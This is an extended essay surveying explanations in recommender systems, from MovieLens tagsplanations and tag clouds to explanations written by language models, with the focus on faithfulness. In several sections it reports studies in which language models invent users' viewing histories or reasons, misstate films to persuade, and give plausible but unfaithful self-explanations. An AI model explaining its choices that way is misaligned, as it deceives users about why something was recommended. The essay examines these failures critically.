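Users also preferred subjective tags, such as "funny", "poignant" and "witty", to factual ones. In earlier research on MovieLens, Sen and colleagues found that users generally preferred factual tags. The difference may lie in the task, since factual tags help people find or file a film, while someone deciding whether to watch it wants to know what it is like.

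*A decentralized trust-aware collaborative filtering recommender system based on weighted items* (2019) reports that the films in the study came from basic collaborative filtering on users' ratings. The tag figures were added afterwards as a justification. Participants who agreed that they understood why the system had recommended a film were therefore reporting an impression, which nobody compared with the algorithm. A survey could have tested their understanding with a "what if" question, a type that *Justification vs. Transparency* lists among the questions people ask of a system. For example, it could have asked whether the film would still be on the list if the user had rated quirky films lower. The experimenters could then have changed the ratings, run the recommender again and marked the answers right or wrong.

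The answers are still somewhat informative, because people do not call every explanation transparent. In *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023), participants rated how well explanations helped them understand the reasoning behind a recommendation. Explanations that described the consequences of choosing an item did not score especially well, which the paper attributes to their lack of insight into how the system had generated the suggestion. Users seem to notice whether an explanation looks like an account of the system's reasoning, as a list of tags with stars and bars does.

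Users' reports that an explanation helped them decide also need checking. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), the style of explanation that participants rated most effective was not the one that did best on the objective measure. The MovieLens survey did include one question that users were well placed to answer, because it was about films they had already seen. Over 80% agreed that the tagsplanation was good given their knowledge of the film, which is decent evidence that the tags described the films accurately.

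### True to the data but not to the model

Tagsplanations are closer to the recommender than explanations built from DBpedia, because they use ratings, which collaborative filtering also learns from. The relevance of "quirky" to *Fargo* comes from ratings, while the fact that Nolan directed *Memento* doesn't depend on them. An explanation is true to the data if the pattern it cites exists in the data the recommending model learned from. It is true to the model, or faithful, only if that pattern helped to produce the recommendation.

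Checking tags against the data can prevent some false explanations. In the earlier invented example, the system recommended film F "because you like quirky films", although F had almost no similarity to the quirky films A and B. If other quirky films were just as dissimilar to F, the correlation between liking quirky films and liking F would be close to zero, and a program that drops tags of low relevance would have dropped this false reason. Counting the people who tagged F "quirky" would not have revealed the error.

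The correlation can also help the user decide. If people who share Maria's taste for quirky films rated *Fargo* highly, she has some reason to expect to like it, regardless of how the system found it. A model that predicts ratings well has probably picked up many of the strong patterns in them, so a high correlation is also weak evidence about the model.

It is only weak evidence because very different models can learn from the same ratings. One baseline in Sen and colleagues' experiments predicts a rating by adding the user's average to the film's average across all users, after adjusting for how generously each user rates. This baseline ranks films in the same order for everyone. If MovieLens had used it, *Fargo* might have topped both Maria's list and the list of someone who can't stand quirky films. Maria's explanation would still show four and a half stars and a bar at 0.8, since neither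 figure depends on the recommender, and she would reasonably conclude that the system had matched the film to her taste.

For the same reason, tagsplanations can hide faults. Suppose a programming error made the recommender use another user's ratings instead of Maria's. The separate explanation program, which reads the correct ratings, would still print sensible reasons for any of the wrongly chosen films that happened to fit her tastes. A faithful explanation would have cited films she had never rated, and she might have complained.

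A tagsplanation that shows Fred five stars beside "zombie" usefully reveals that the data about him are stale. But if he corrected the stars and the recommender kept using his old ratings, it would keep recommending zombie films. The correction works only if the recommender ranks by tags or if the change somehow reaches the ratings it uses.

### From lists to clouds

A tag cloud presents the same kind of material as a block of words in different sizes. Gedikli, Ge and Jannach (2011), in *Explaining Online Recommendations Using Personalized Tag Clouds*, expected people to take in a cloud faster than a table. They compared three explanations:

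- A keyword table listed 20 words that a program had extracted from descriptions of the film, each with a numerical strength.
- A plain tag cloud showed users' tags, with larger type for tags that more people had applied to the film.
- A personalised cloud added colour, with blue for tags the user would probably like in this film, red for tags they would probably dislike, and black for the rest.

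A keyword's strength was the number of times it appeared multiplied by how much more likely it was to appear in films the user had liked than in films they had disliked. For example, a word that appeared three times and was four times as likely to appear in liked films as in disliked ones had a strength of 12.

The colours were based on a different idea of tag preference from the one in tagsplanations. A viewer may enjoy Bruce Willis in action films but dislike him in romantic ones, and an average over all his films would make the viewer seem indifferent to him. Gedikli and colleagues therefore let people rate a tag separately for each film. To colour a tag on a film the user had not seen, the program combined the tag ratings of users with the most similar tastes. It coloured the tag blue if the result was at least 3.5 out of 5 and red if it was 2 or less.

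*Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds*, by Gedikli, Ge and Jannach, describes the experiment more fully. Nineteen people first rated at least 15 films each, along with the films' tags. A few weeks later, a standard collaborative filtering algorithm based on similar users recommended films to them. They saw each explanation without the film's title and rated the film from the explanation alone, while the software timed them. The experimenters discarded ratings of films that participants recognised. After going through all the explanations, participants saw the titles, read about the films on sites such as Wikipedia and IMDb, and rated the films again. They also rated the three interfaces on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

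| Measure | Keyword table | Plain cloud | Personalised cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to rate a film (seconds) | 30.72 | 13.53 | 10.66 |
| Average satisfaction | 1.87 | 3.74 | 3.87 |
| First rating minus second rating, average | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Standard deviation of that difference | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Correlation of first and second ratings | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

People were significantly faster with both clouds than with the keyword table, and liked the clouds significantly more. The two clouds did not differ significantly in time or satisfaction.

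The effectiveness figures are ambiguous, because an average difference near zero can mean either that people judged films accurately or that their overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The standard deviations, all about one point, suggest a good deal of cancelling. Combining them with the averages gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 1.10 points for the keyword table, 1.02 for the plain cloud and 1.03 for the personalised one. The clouds' improvement over the table is small, and colour adds nothing to it. The clouds have a larger advantage in the correlations, so they probably did help people tell the films they would like from the ones they wouldn't.

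The experiment also does not show whether the tags or the cloud layout made the difference, because the words changed along with the layout. A program picked the words in the table, while people chose the words in the clouds. Gedikli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and planned to test content and presentation separately. Felfernig and colleagues nonetheless cite Gedikli's work as showing that graphical tag clouds outperform verbal explanations. The experiment also had few participants, mostly students at the researchers' own institution.

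The most important result for transparency is that the plain cloud did nearly as well as the personalised one. *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025) classes such clouds as post-hoc explanations, and this one has about as little connection to the recommender as an explanation can have. Everyone who is recommended the same film sees the same cloud, so it can't tell them why the system picked the film for them in particular. But participants were judging films whose titles they could not see, and a good description is enough for that task.

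The personalised cloud has a slightly closer link to the recommender, since both relied on users with similar tastes. But the recommender averaged those users' ratings of films, while the cloud's colours came from their ratings of tags. A red "violence" tag would not mean that the algorithm had counted violence against the film.

### Ten explanations compared

The 2011 experiment did not measure perceived transparency. *How should I explain?* (Gedikli, Jannach and Ge, 2014) reports a study that did, the 105-person laboratory study mentioned earlier. It compared ten types of explanation, including both tag clouds and several displays from earlier research, and tag clouds were among the most effective.

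Tag clouds were also particularly good at raising perceived transparency and satisfaction, although they demanded more mental effort. They had been faster in 2011 because they were compared with a table of 20 keywords with numbers, which takes longer to read than a cloud. Here the alternatives included a single statistic, which takes less time. Users were apparently willing to do the extra reading, so designers should be cautious about treating the fastest explanation as the best.

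Colour mattered more for perceived transparency than for accuracy. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) reports that the personalised tag cloud scored higher than the plain one on perceived transparency and was modestly more satisfying. The review also lists the personalised cloud ahead of explanations that gave the system's confidence or described similar users (neighbours).

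The comparison with neighbours gives a reason to doubt that these scores measure transparency. In collaborative filtering of the kind used in 2011, the algorithm averages the neighbours' ratings to make its prediction. A chart of those ratings would therefore show users part of the real calculation, whereas a tag cloud would show none of it. People may feel that they understand a recommendation when they can see how the film relates to their tastes, which a chart of strangers' ratings doesn't show.

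### Bad tags, duplicate tags and missing tags

Even a perfect formula depends on the tags users enter. By the time of Sen and colleagues' research, MovieLens users had applied 13,558 different tags a total of 84,155 times, or about six times each on average. Many of these tags were of little help to other users. One user in the study considered "serial killer" a good tag and "sure thing" a poor one. A poor tag can make an explanation wrong about the film or meaningless, so the natural remedy is to filter tags by quality.

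*Towards Understanding User Preferences from User Tagging Behavior for Personalization* (2015) compared how often people mentioned a tag for an image with how highly they ranked it, and found only a slight correlation. The result concerns images, but it casts some doubt on the plain tag cloud's assumption that the most frequently applied tags deserve the largest type, since the most obvious features of a film may not be the ones people care about.

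Duplicate tags can make an explanation misleading even when every tag is accurate. On MovieLens, *Toy Story* has both "animated" and "animation". A list that shows both with long bars appears to give two reasons instead of one, and the duplicate takes up a line that a different tag could have filled. In a tag cloud, duplicates can make a reason look less important than it is. If 16 people write "animated", 14 write "animation" and 20 write "pixar", then "pixar" gets the largest type, although 30 people tagged the film as animated. Movie Tuner's limit on similarity would remove one of the two tags from the screen, but their uses would still be counted separately unless someone merged the tags first.

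Missing tags are harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Suppose Maria gave one star to a fourth quirky film that nobody had tagged. If the film had been tagged "quirky" with a weight of 0.4, her preference for the tag would have been 4.3 / 1.3 = 3.31, or three and a half stars instead of four and a half. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. Participants in Gedikli and colleagues' study rated four times as many tags on films they gave at least 4 points as on films they rated lower, and Vig's earlier research found that people apply more tags to films they like. Films that would reveal a dislike may therefore have the fewest tags.

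Software can fill some of the gaps. For Movie Tuner, Vig's group collected users' judgements of tag relevance for more than 50,000 tag-film pairs and trained models to predict the relevance of any tag to any film. The best model was off by an average of 0.85 on a five-point scale, accurate enough to tell a very violent film from a gentle one but not to rank two fairly violent ones. The method also works only for existing tags. If the recommendation model has grouped films by a quality that users enjoy but have never put into words, no tag describes it, and the explanation will use the closest tag available.

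## Explanations written by language models

A tag-based explanation can use only the words that users have attached to items. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary prose, are not limited to those words. A designer can give one a film's description, perhaps with a list of films the viewer has enjoyed, and ask why the viewer might like this one. The language model will write a reason regardless of which recommending model chose the film, and the reason can include details that were not in the input.

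### What the writer has to go on

What a language model can truthfully say depends on its prompt, the text it receives. In the invented example from earlier, collaborative filtering recommended film F mainly because the user had liked film C. Each extra item in the prompt lets the writer support a further kind of sentence about that recommendation:

| The prompt contains | A sentence the writer could support | What it would have to guess |
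|---|---|---|
| A description of F | "F is a quirky comedy." | Anything about the user |
| Also the user's history | "You gave high ratings to A and B, which are quirky too." | Whether those ratings affected the choice |
| Also facts retrieved from a database | "F and A have the same screenwriter." | Whether the screenwriter affected the choice |
| Also a record of the calculation | "Your rating of C contributed most of F's score." | What happened outside the calculation, such as the removal of unlicensed films |

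When a language model is given any of the first three prompts, the reason it writes after "We recommended F because" is a guess. Some researchers use such prompts on purpose. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), for example, some prompts leave the language model unable to say anything truthful about the user's preferences or the recommender.

Facts about the item are the easiest part of an explanation to get right. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), researchers gave the language model writing the explanations a verified sustainability attribute of each item. According to a second language model used as a judge, 99.2% of the explanations stated the attribute and none contradicted it. The task was narrow, though, because the first model only had to repeat one supplied fact.

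Giving the language model a record of how the recommendation was calculated is more difficult, and the language model may still misreport it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that language models can distort a faithful technical explanation by overinterpreting it, leaving parts out or inventing causes. They recommend tightly constrained prompts, a fixed output format and a separate checking step.

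### Learning to explain from reviews

Earlier researchers trained their own text generators, which required many example explanations. For these they used customer reviews, assuming that a guest's review of a hotel explains why the hotel suited that guest. Many of these generators, including PETER, which later studies often use for comparison, learned to predict a user's rating and write the user's review at the same time.

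Colas, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-grounded Natural Language Recommendation Explanation*, criticize training on reviews because reviews are subjective, often contain little information, and don't exist for new items. For the film *Paths of Glory*, a review-trained system might produce "good performances all around", which would fit thousands of films. Colas and colleagues instead gave their model facts such as the film's director and the war in which it is set, and trained it to write text like the catalogue's description.

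This makes the output more informative and works for new items. But the catalogue has one description of *Paths of Glory* for everyone, so the training text contains no examples of reasons that suit one viewer and not another. The user's purchase history is part of the input, but the explanation leaves any fit between the item and the user implicit.

*FIRE* makes the more basic objection that a review gives a customer's opinion, while an explanation should give the system's reasoning. For example, one generator explained a restaurant recommendation with "we ordered the drunken noodles and pad thai", which describes a meal but gives no reason to recommend the restaurant. The generated explanations are also repetitive. Only 8% of PETER's hotel explanations were distinct sentences, compared with 98% of the real reviews.

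The usual scores did not reveal these problems because they measure how closely the output resembles a real review. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that the two texts share. In one of *FIRE*'s examples, the review praises a rooftop bar's view at sunset, and the generated text says that guests can watch the sun go down from the top-floor lounge. The meaning is almost the same, but the BLEU score is 0.00 and the ROUGE score is 0.08. A score based on the meanings of individual words can instead be too high. It is 0.94 for a scrambled sentence that ends "city view love I".

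None of these scores involves the recommending model. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) improves on word-matching by breaking Amazon reviews into individual statements and checking the generated text against them. This tests factual accuracy, but reviews are still the standard.

### Giving the writer the model's own features

*FIRE* also proposes a system, of the same name, that gives the writer a record of the prediction:

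1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads past reviews and lists the needs they imply and the features they mention. From praise for a selection of hot and cold dishes, it extracts a need for variety and the feature "diverse food offerings".
2. A clustering program groups similar phrases together.
3. For each user and each item, the system counts how often each group comes up and adds up the ratings in those reviews.
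4. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion of the item will be positive, neutral or negative.
5. SHAP, a technique from game theory, calculates how much each number contributed to the prediction.
6. GPT-4.1-mini receives the names of the most influential groups and the predicted opinion, and writes 20 to 30 words connecting a need to a feature.

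SHAP averages a feature's effect on a model's prediction over the different orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a model predicts a 0.5 chance of a positive opinion given no information about a hotel, 0.7 given only that the rooms are quiet, 0.6 given only that there is a pool, and 0.9 given both. Quiet rooms add 0.2 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so they get 0.25. The pool gets 0.15 by the same method, and the two together account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

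FIRE predicted opinions about as accurately as its rivals. To assess the explanations, the researchers checked how often the need and feature in an explanation matched those in the user's own review. The closest rival was PRAG, which writes explanations from passages it retrieves from past reviews.

| Data | Needs matched, FIRE | Needs matched, PRAG | Features matched, FIRE | Features matched, PRAG |
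|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor hotels | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Amazon films | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Yelp restaurants | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

FIRE did better on hotels and films but not on restaurants. More importantly, the scores again measure how well an explanation agrees with the review the customer later wrote, which is an odd test for a system designed to stop treating reviews as explanations. The case for its faithfulness rests on its design, in which the language model is given SHAP's results to write from.

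In one side-by-side example, a guest wrote that a hotel had never disappointed them, but PRAG's explanation cited a flooded bathroom and rude staff. *FIRE* calls this faithfulness to data, because PRAG draws on other guests' reports, which may have had nothing to do with the prediction for this guest.

FIRE's last step can still add reasons that were not part of the prediction. In one failure, the generated text presents an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms as a match for someone who wants convenient dining. The prompt requires a link between a need and a feature, so the language model writes one. SHAP scores the need and the feature separately, so its scores don't show that the prediction model connected them.

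An explanation can also get wrong whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. FIRE picks the features with the largest effects in either direction, and its published list of what goes into the prompt includes their names but not their direction. If the pool had counted against the hotel, the language model could present it as an attraction. A company could fix this by adding a plus or minus sign to each feature, but it would also need a recommending model with named inputs, which FIRE gets by building its own model.

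### Reasons that feed the prediction

In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) generate the explanation first and give it to the recommending model as input, reversing the usual order. Their system, RecPIE, recommends places on Google Maps. A language model writes one reason why a person might like a place and one why they might not. A smaller language model converts both texts into numbers, and a neural network combines these with what it has learned about the person, the place and the person's past visits to predict a rating.

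The language model then earns a reward that depends on how close the prediction was:

reward = 1 / (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

In one example, a customer gave a coffee shop 5 stars and RecPIE predicted 4.83, for a reward of 1 / (1 + 0.17) = 0.85. A rival system predicted 4.09, which would have received 0.52. Over many rounds, the language model that writes the reasons learns to produce ones that help the network predict ratings. RecPIE's root-mean-square error was 3.28% lower than the best of 21 other systems.

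The text is therefore part of the computation, so these explanations are not decoupled in the usual sense. But a sentence can influence a prediction without describing how the model made it. The network receives the sentence as numbers, and its prediction might depend on the sentence's topic or tone rather than the reason it gives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding useful text does not guarantee faithful text.

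A reported deletion test provides some evidence that the explanations are connected to the predicted ratings. Removing a place from the person's history changed the predicted rating 1.71 times as much when the explanation named that place as when it didn't. For the four rival systems, the ratio was between 1.04 and 1.49.

A second test used four cases where the right reason seemed obvious. In one, a person who had recently visited Joy Sushi and Yugen Ramen was recommended a Japanese tapas restaurant, and the explanation passed if it mentioned either visit. RecPIE and all its rivals passed all four cases. However, the researchers chose the "right" reasons by common sense, without establishing what the recommending model had relied on, so an explanation could pass by pointing out an obvious similarity, such as the type of cuisine, without drawing on any information about the model.

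### Whose reasons?

Wang and colleagues also compared RecPIE's explanations with reasons in the REASONER dataset that people had given for their own choices. These reasons are a better standard than reviews, which describe the experience after a visit. RecPIE's explanations covered 29.8% of the aspects people mentioned, only slightly more than the best rival's 28.2%, and were somewhat closer to people's wording and meaning.

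In a separate study, 566 people imagined having visited ten listed places and chose the most informative of five explanations for a new recommendation. They chose RecPIE's explanation 61.5% of the time and PETER's, the next most popular, 16.6% of the time. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this shows that the reasons seemed plausible for someone with that history. The study couldn't test whether the reasons matched the participants' own motives.

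Wang and colleagues call an explanation's agreement with the user's reasons "user-side faithfulness", and note that others call it plausibility. An explanation can agree with the user's reasons and still misstate why the model recommended something. Suppose Ana goes to a café because it is a quiet place to work, but the system recommended it because customers of her favourite bakery also go there. "It's a quiet place to work" would match Ana's reason but misstate the basis for the recommendation, while "People who go to your bakery also come here" would give the actual basis but not match Ana's reason.

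A language model trained to match users' own reasons would also learn to hide the recommending model's mistakes. If the recommending model had wrongly inferred that Ana likes live music, the explanation "because you like live music" would be faithful to that model but would score badly against Ana's stated reasons.

### Retrieval and the wrong kind of support

Language models sometimes invent facts. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. *MATRAG* (Mehta, 2026) applies this method to recommendation. One copy of a language model profiles the user, a second retrieves facts about the items from a knowledge graph, a third ranks the items and writes out a chain of reasoning, and a fourth turns that chain into an explanation.

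Mehta measures "faithfulness" as the share of an explanation's claims that follow from the retrieved facts or the written reasoning. The system scored 0.847 on Amazon electronics, against 0.751 for the best rival. This measure is useful because it should catch many invented directors and product features, but it doesn't compare the explanation with the ranking calculation, which adds up a score from similar users, a score from matching attributes and a score from the language model's own assessment.

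Invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the system has to choose between two films:

| Film | Similar users (× 0.6) | Attributes (× 0.2) | Language model (× 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.52 |

The system recommends X and writes, "Christopher Nolan directed X, and he also directed *The Prestige*, which you liked." If the knowledge graph and the user's history support both claims, the explanation gets a perfect score of 1.0, even though X won because of its similar-users score. On the other two scores alone, Y would have beaten X by 0.28 to 0.16.

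The written chain of reasoning could close this gap if it included the three scores accurately. But a language model writes the chain too, and Mehta's measure counts it as evidence without a check against the arithmetic.

Twelve experts, including product managers and designers, also rated the explanations, and 87.4% of MATRAG's scored at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and trustworthiness. The trustworthiness question asked whether an explanation seemed honest and reliable. One expert praised the use of concrete facts such as "directed by Christopher Nolan", but such facts would sound just as reliable in the example above. The paper's recommendation accuracy figures should also be read with some caution, because its abstract reports a 12.7% improvement in hit rate over leading alternatives, while its tables show 9% to 11%.

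### When accuracy costs persuasion

Conversational recommenders, which discuss suggestions with the user in a chat, have a stronger incentive to say what the user wants to hear. *Beyond Persuasion* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that presents *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy to someone who doesn't know the film.

Qin and colleagues examined one such system's explanations and found that the less credible ones matched what the user had said more closely and the facts about the film less closely. A user who asks for something funny may therefore be told that a thriller is funny. The researchers suggest that training language models on human approval may encourage this, though they didn't test the idea.

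In PC-CRS, a language model writes the explanation using facts about the film and one of six persuasion strategies, such as citing awards or other viewers' ratings. A critic, also a language model, then compares the draft with the facts and requests corrections. In conversations about films from a standard dataset, PC-CRS scored higher than the best rival on both credibility (4.15 versus 3.87 out of 5) and persuasiveness (82.12 versus 76.77), so accuracy and persuasion can improve together.

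When PC-CRS explanations of middling credibility went through more rounds of correction, their credibility rose, but their persuasiveness could fall. This happened because the system often fixed a false claim by deleting it, and some of the explanations' appeal had come from the false claims.

The persuasiveness score itself can favour exaggeration. GPT-4, playing the user, rates its wish to watch a film from 1 to 5 after seeing the title, again after reading the explanation, and finally after reading full information about the film. The score is

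persuasiveness = 1 − (final − after explanation) / (final − after title)

Suppose a user's wish to watch a film is rated 2 after seeing the title and 4 after seeing the full information. An explanation that raises the wish to 4 scores 1, while one that oversells the film and raises it to 5 scores 1.5. The formula penalises overselling only when the film is less appealing than its title suggested. GPT-4's ratings agreed moderately with people's, with correlations of 0.59 for the wish to watch and 0.62 for credibility. The users in the conversations were also simulated.

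Credibility here means agreement with facts about the film, so even a perfect score would leave the system's reasons for recommending it unknown. Under one of the six strategies, "logical appeal", the language model is instructed to present the system's reasoning faithfully, for instance by describing how a film's genre fits the user's taste. But a separate program finds the films by comparing numerical representations of text, and the language model receives only the conversation, the film's details and the strategy, so it has to make up that reasoning.

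Correcting false claims doesn't prevent one-sidedness either. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a personalised explanation can be factually correct and still mention only an item's good points. A model that writes this way would tend to omit details like the spa website's note that a resort served no kosher food.

### When one model chooses and explains

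Some newer systems ask a single language model both to pick an item and to explain the choice. The explanation then comes from the model that made the choice, but Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this solves the lack of transparency. First, a language model has no access to information about the process that produced its answer, so it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. Second, asking for an explanation can change the decision. Third, models can produce coherent but misleading reasons, partly because they tend to agree with the people they are talking to.

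A language model might recommend a famous film because the title appears often in its training data, then write "because you enjoy slow dramas" after finding two slow dramas in the user's history.

Even so, these explanations are often informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its behavior in related cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people too, though how much depended on how the researchers created the related cases. Neither paper tested recommenders, and explanations that improve predictions on average can still be wrong about why a particular film was recommended.

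Larger models may explain their own answers more faithfully. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed small edits to a text that should change their own answer, and the edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the relationship with size breaks down above a modest level of ability, so a company can't assume that its newest model explains itself faithfully.

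These explanations are awkward to check because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, removing a comma can change the result. If a recommendation changes after an engineer deletes the slow dramas from a user's history, the cause might be the missing films or just the altered text. Repeating the original prompt and making other edits of similar size would help distinguish these causes.

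*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a check of this kind to train models. The researchers insert a fact into a prompt, see whether the model's decision changes, and reward the model for mentioning the fact if and only if it made a difference. In a film recommender, the fact might be that the user's children will be watching. If the choice switches from a thriller to a cartoon, the explanation should mention the children. If the system would have chosen the cartoon anyway, the explanation "perfect for watching with your children" would lose the reward, even though it may be good advice.

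## Experiments on what users notice

Users can see the reason given for a film but not the computation that recommended it. To tell a real reason from a merely plausible one, they have only the wording and what they already know about the film and themselves. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* gives an idea of how much the wording helps by comparing explanations based on a recommender's actual path to a film with explanations whose writer knew nothing about the recommender.

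### Explanations written from almost nothing

The recommender in this experiment records how it reached each film. It uses a knowledge graph, a network that links films to their genres, directors and actors and to the people who watched them. A program that has learned by trial and error moves through the network from a user to a film the user hasn't seen, and the path it takes is the basis for the recommendation. One path led from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the genre "drama film", and finally to *Dark Water*.

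A language model then wrote the explanations. The researchers varied what its prompt contained: a description of the reader (a casual viewer, or someone who understands recommenders), up to 20 films from the user's history, information about the recommender and the path, and a stated goal of making the recommender more transparent. They tried 18 combinations and showed explanations from five of them to 216 people. Each person saw eight explanations, all from the same combination, and rated six statements about each one from 1 to 5. One statement was "The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation."

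| Path | Viewing history | Reader described as casual viewer | Transparency goal | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 3.63 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.57 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 3.49 |
| No | Yes | No | No | 3.49 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 3.12 |

The top-rated explanations came from a writer that was given the film to explain but no information about the user's tastes or the recommender. The researchers read a sample of the output and found that a language model in this position invented a viewing history or a fondness for some genre. Two other language models did the same. The explanations that reported the real path were rated lowest, by almost 0.4 points.

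Of the six statements, participants agreed most strongly that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations, at 3.78 on average. In four of the five groups, the writer had no information about how the recommender worked. An explanation that mentions a taste the user doesn't have might still alert them to an unsuitable film, but it couldn't show them what had gone wrong.

### Were people choosing fiction over fact?

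The human ratings can't separate the effect of an explanation's truth from the effect of its length, so we can't conclude from them that people prefer invented reasons to real ones. The path explanations averaged 28 words and a single sentence, the shortest of all 18 combinations, and nobody rated a short invented explanation or a long one based on the path. The longest combination averaged about 150 words, though only language models rated those explanations. Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from people (a correlation of 0.46), and so did explanations that were harder to read. The path was also often a weak reason, such as "You watched one drama and here is another," which would not impress many people.

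Fourteen language models rated all 18 combinations, and their ratings suggest that length does not fully explain the differences in score. When the prompt contained the path, a description of the recommender and the viewing history, the writer used the path and ignored the history. Its explanations were longer than the bare path explanations but scored only about 0.25 higher. The four combinations that left out the path and were also shown to people scored at least 0.87 higher than the bare path. However, the language models rated the bare path lower than people did (2.61 against 3.12), so their ratings are an uncertain guide to how people would have rated the longer version.

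In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) report an experiment with 759 people. Mentioning more films from the viewer's past improved perceptions of the explanation and raised the intention to watch, but excessive detail could feel redundant.

The first two rows of the table give a cleaner comparison because their prompts differed only in whether they included the viewing history. Ratings averaged 3.57 with the real history and 3.63 without it. This difference is too small to show that inventing the user's tastes helped, and all four of the top averages lie within 0.14 of each other. But explanations based on invented tastes were rated no lower on average. Participants also varied widely in their individual judgements, with agreement between 0.04 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

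An important limit of this result is that participants judged recommendations made for someone else, so an invented love of crime dramas was not a false claim about their own tastes. The researchers acknowledge that people may catch such errors more easily in their own recommendations. Even then, people would have no way to catch an invented account of how the recommender works.

Participants also rated explanations as more transparent when the prompt stated transparency as a goal, and the effect was medium-sized. Neither of the two prompts that stated the goal contained any information about the recommender. One of the three prompts that didn't state it was the unpopular path prompt, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, the writer could evidently make an explanation sound transparent without explaining how the recommender worked.

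### Borrowing a reason from a simpler recommender

A designer can avoid invented facts and still leave the recommending model unexamined. Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira, in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods* (2020), do this by asking whether a simpler recommender would also have suggested the film:

1. A complex model recommends a film. The researchers used matrix factorisation and an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a user's viewing record and reconstructs it with likely additions.
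2. Six simple recommenders score the same film for the same user. One looks at popularity, for example, and another at whether the film shares actors, a director or genres with a film the user liked.
3. If a simple recommender's score passes a threshold, which the researchers set by hand, its explanation becomes available.
4. The program picks one of the available explanations at random. If there are none, it prints "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you."

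One of the simple recommenders compares the audiences of two films:

overlap = number of people who watched both / number who watched at least one

Suppose that 300 people watched both films and 1,200 watched at least one, an overlap of 0.25. If the threshold were 0.2, the program could tell a user who had watched the first film that many people who like it also like the second. That would be a reasonable description of the two audiences, but the program's sentence begins "This movie was recommended to you because", and the complex model may have recommended the film on a different basis. Shmaryahu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not transparent.

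At least one of the simple methods other than popularity could explain 65% of the recommendations in the study (82% of the autoencoder's and 52% of matrix factorisation's). The paper calls this share "fidelity", as Peake and Wang did with their association rules, but it measures only whether a simple method and the model recommend the same film.

The study had 207 participants, mostly engineering students. Each picked five films they liked and then rated recommended films, some with explanations and some without. Finally, they rated the explanations themselves from 1 to 5. The audience-overlap explanation had the highest average rating, 3.83, and the popularity explanation had the lowest, 3.26. The default sentence, which gives no reason, averaged 3.66, higher than the explanation based on similar users (3.59) and slightly lower than the ones based on shared actors and genres (3.74) or similar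 plot descriptions (3.73).

The default explanation may have had an advantage. In the previous stage it appeared only when no other was available. If the same was true here, participants never saw it next to a more specific reason. They could see several of the other explanations for the same film. *From latent factors to language* (2025), a study of explanations written by language models, gave each participant only one type because asking people to compare explanations suggests to them that some must be better than others.

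People also liked films more when a simple recommender could explain them, apparently because those films were better recommendations and not because the explanations were shown. Films shown with the reason "shares actors, a director or genres with a film you liked" averaged 4.41, compared with 3.69 for films shown without any explanation, but films for which that reason was available and not shown averaged 4.40. With the audience-overlap reason, films did slightly worse when the explanation appeared (4.04) than when it didn't (4.27). Shmaryahu and colleagues accept that the effect of the explanations on behaviour is unclear.

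This supports their method, though not as a source of transparency. If a film suits the user better when a simple recommender agrees with the complex one, an explanation that reports the agreement helps the user judge the film.

In the final questionnaire, 60% of participants said the explanations were mostly appropriate, and 62% said they would like them in a service such as Netflix. They thought explanations should be easy to understand, accurate, convincing and short. The only property they did not consider important was a full account of how the recommender works. Knowledge of the field seems to have made little difference. Of the participants, 52 had taken a course on recommender systems, and the researchers found no significant differences in behaviour or answers between the various groups.

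Shmaryahu and colleagues take this as evidence that users prefer short, simple reasons to an account of the mechanism. But no participant saw a full account, so they were comparing the explanations with one they imagined. They also didn't know that what followed the word "because" might not be the real reason for the recommendation. A user may not care how matrix factorisation works and still object to a false statement about why the system recommended a film.

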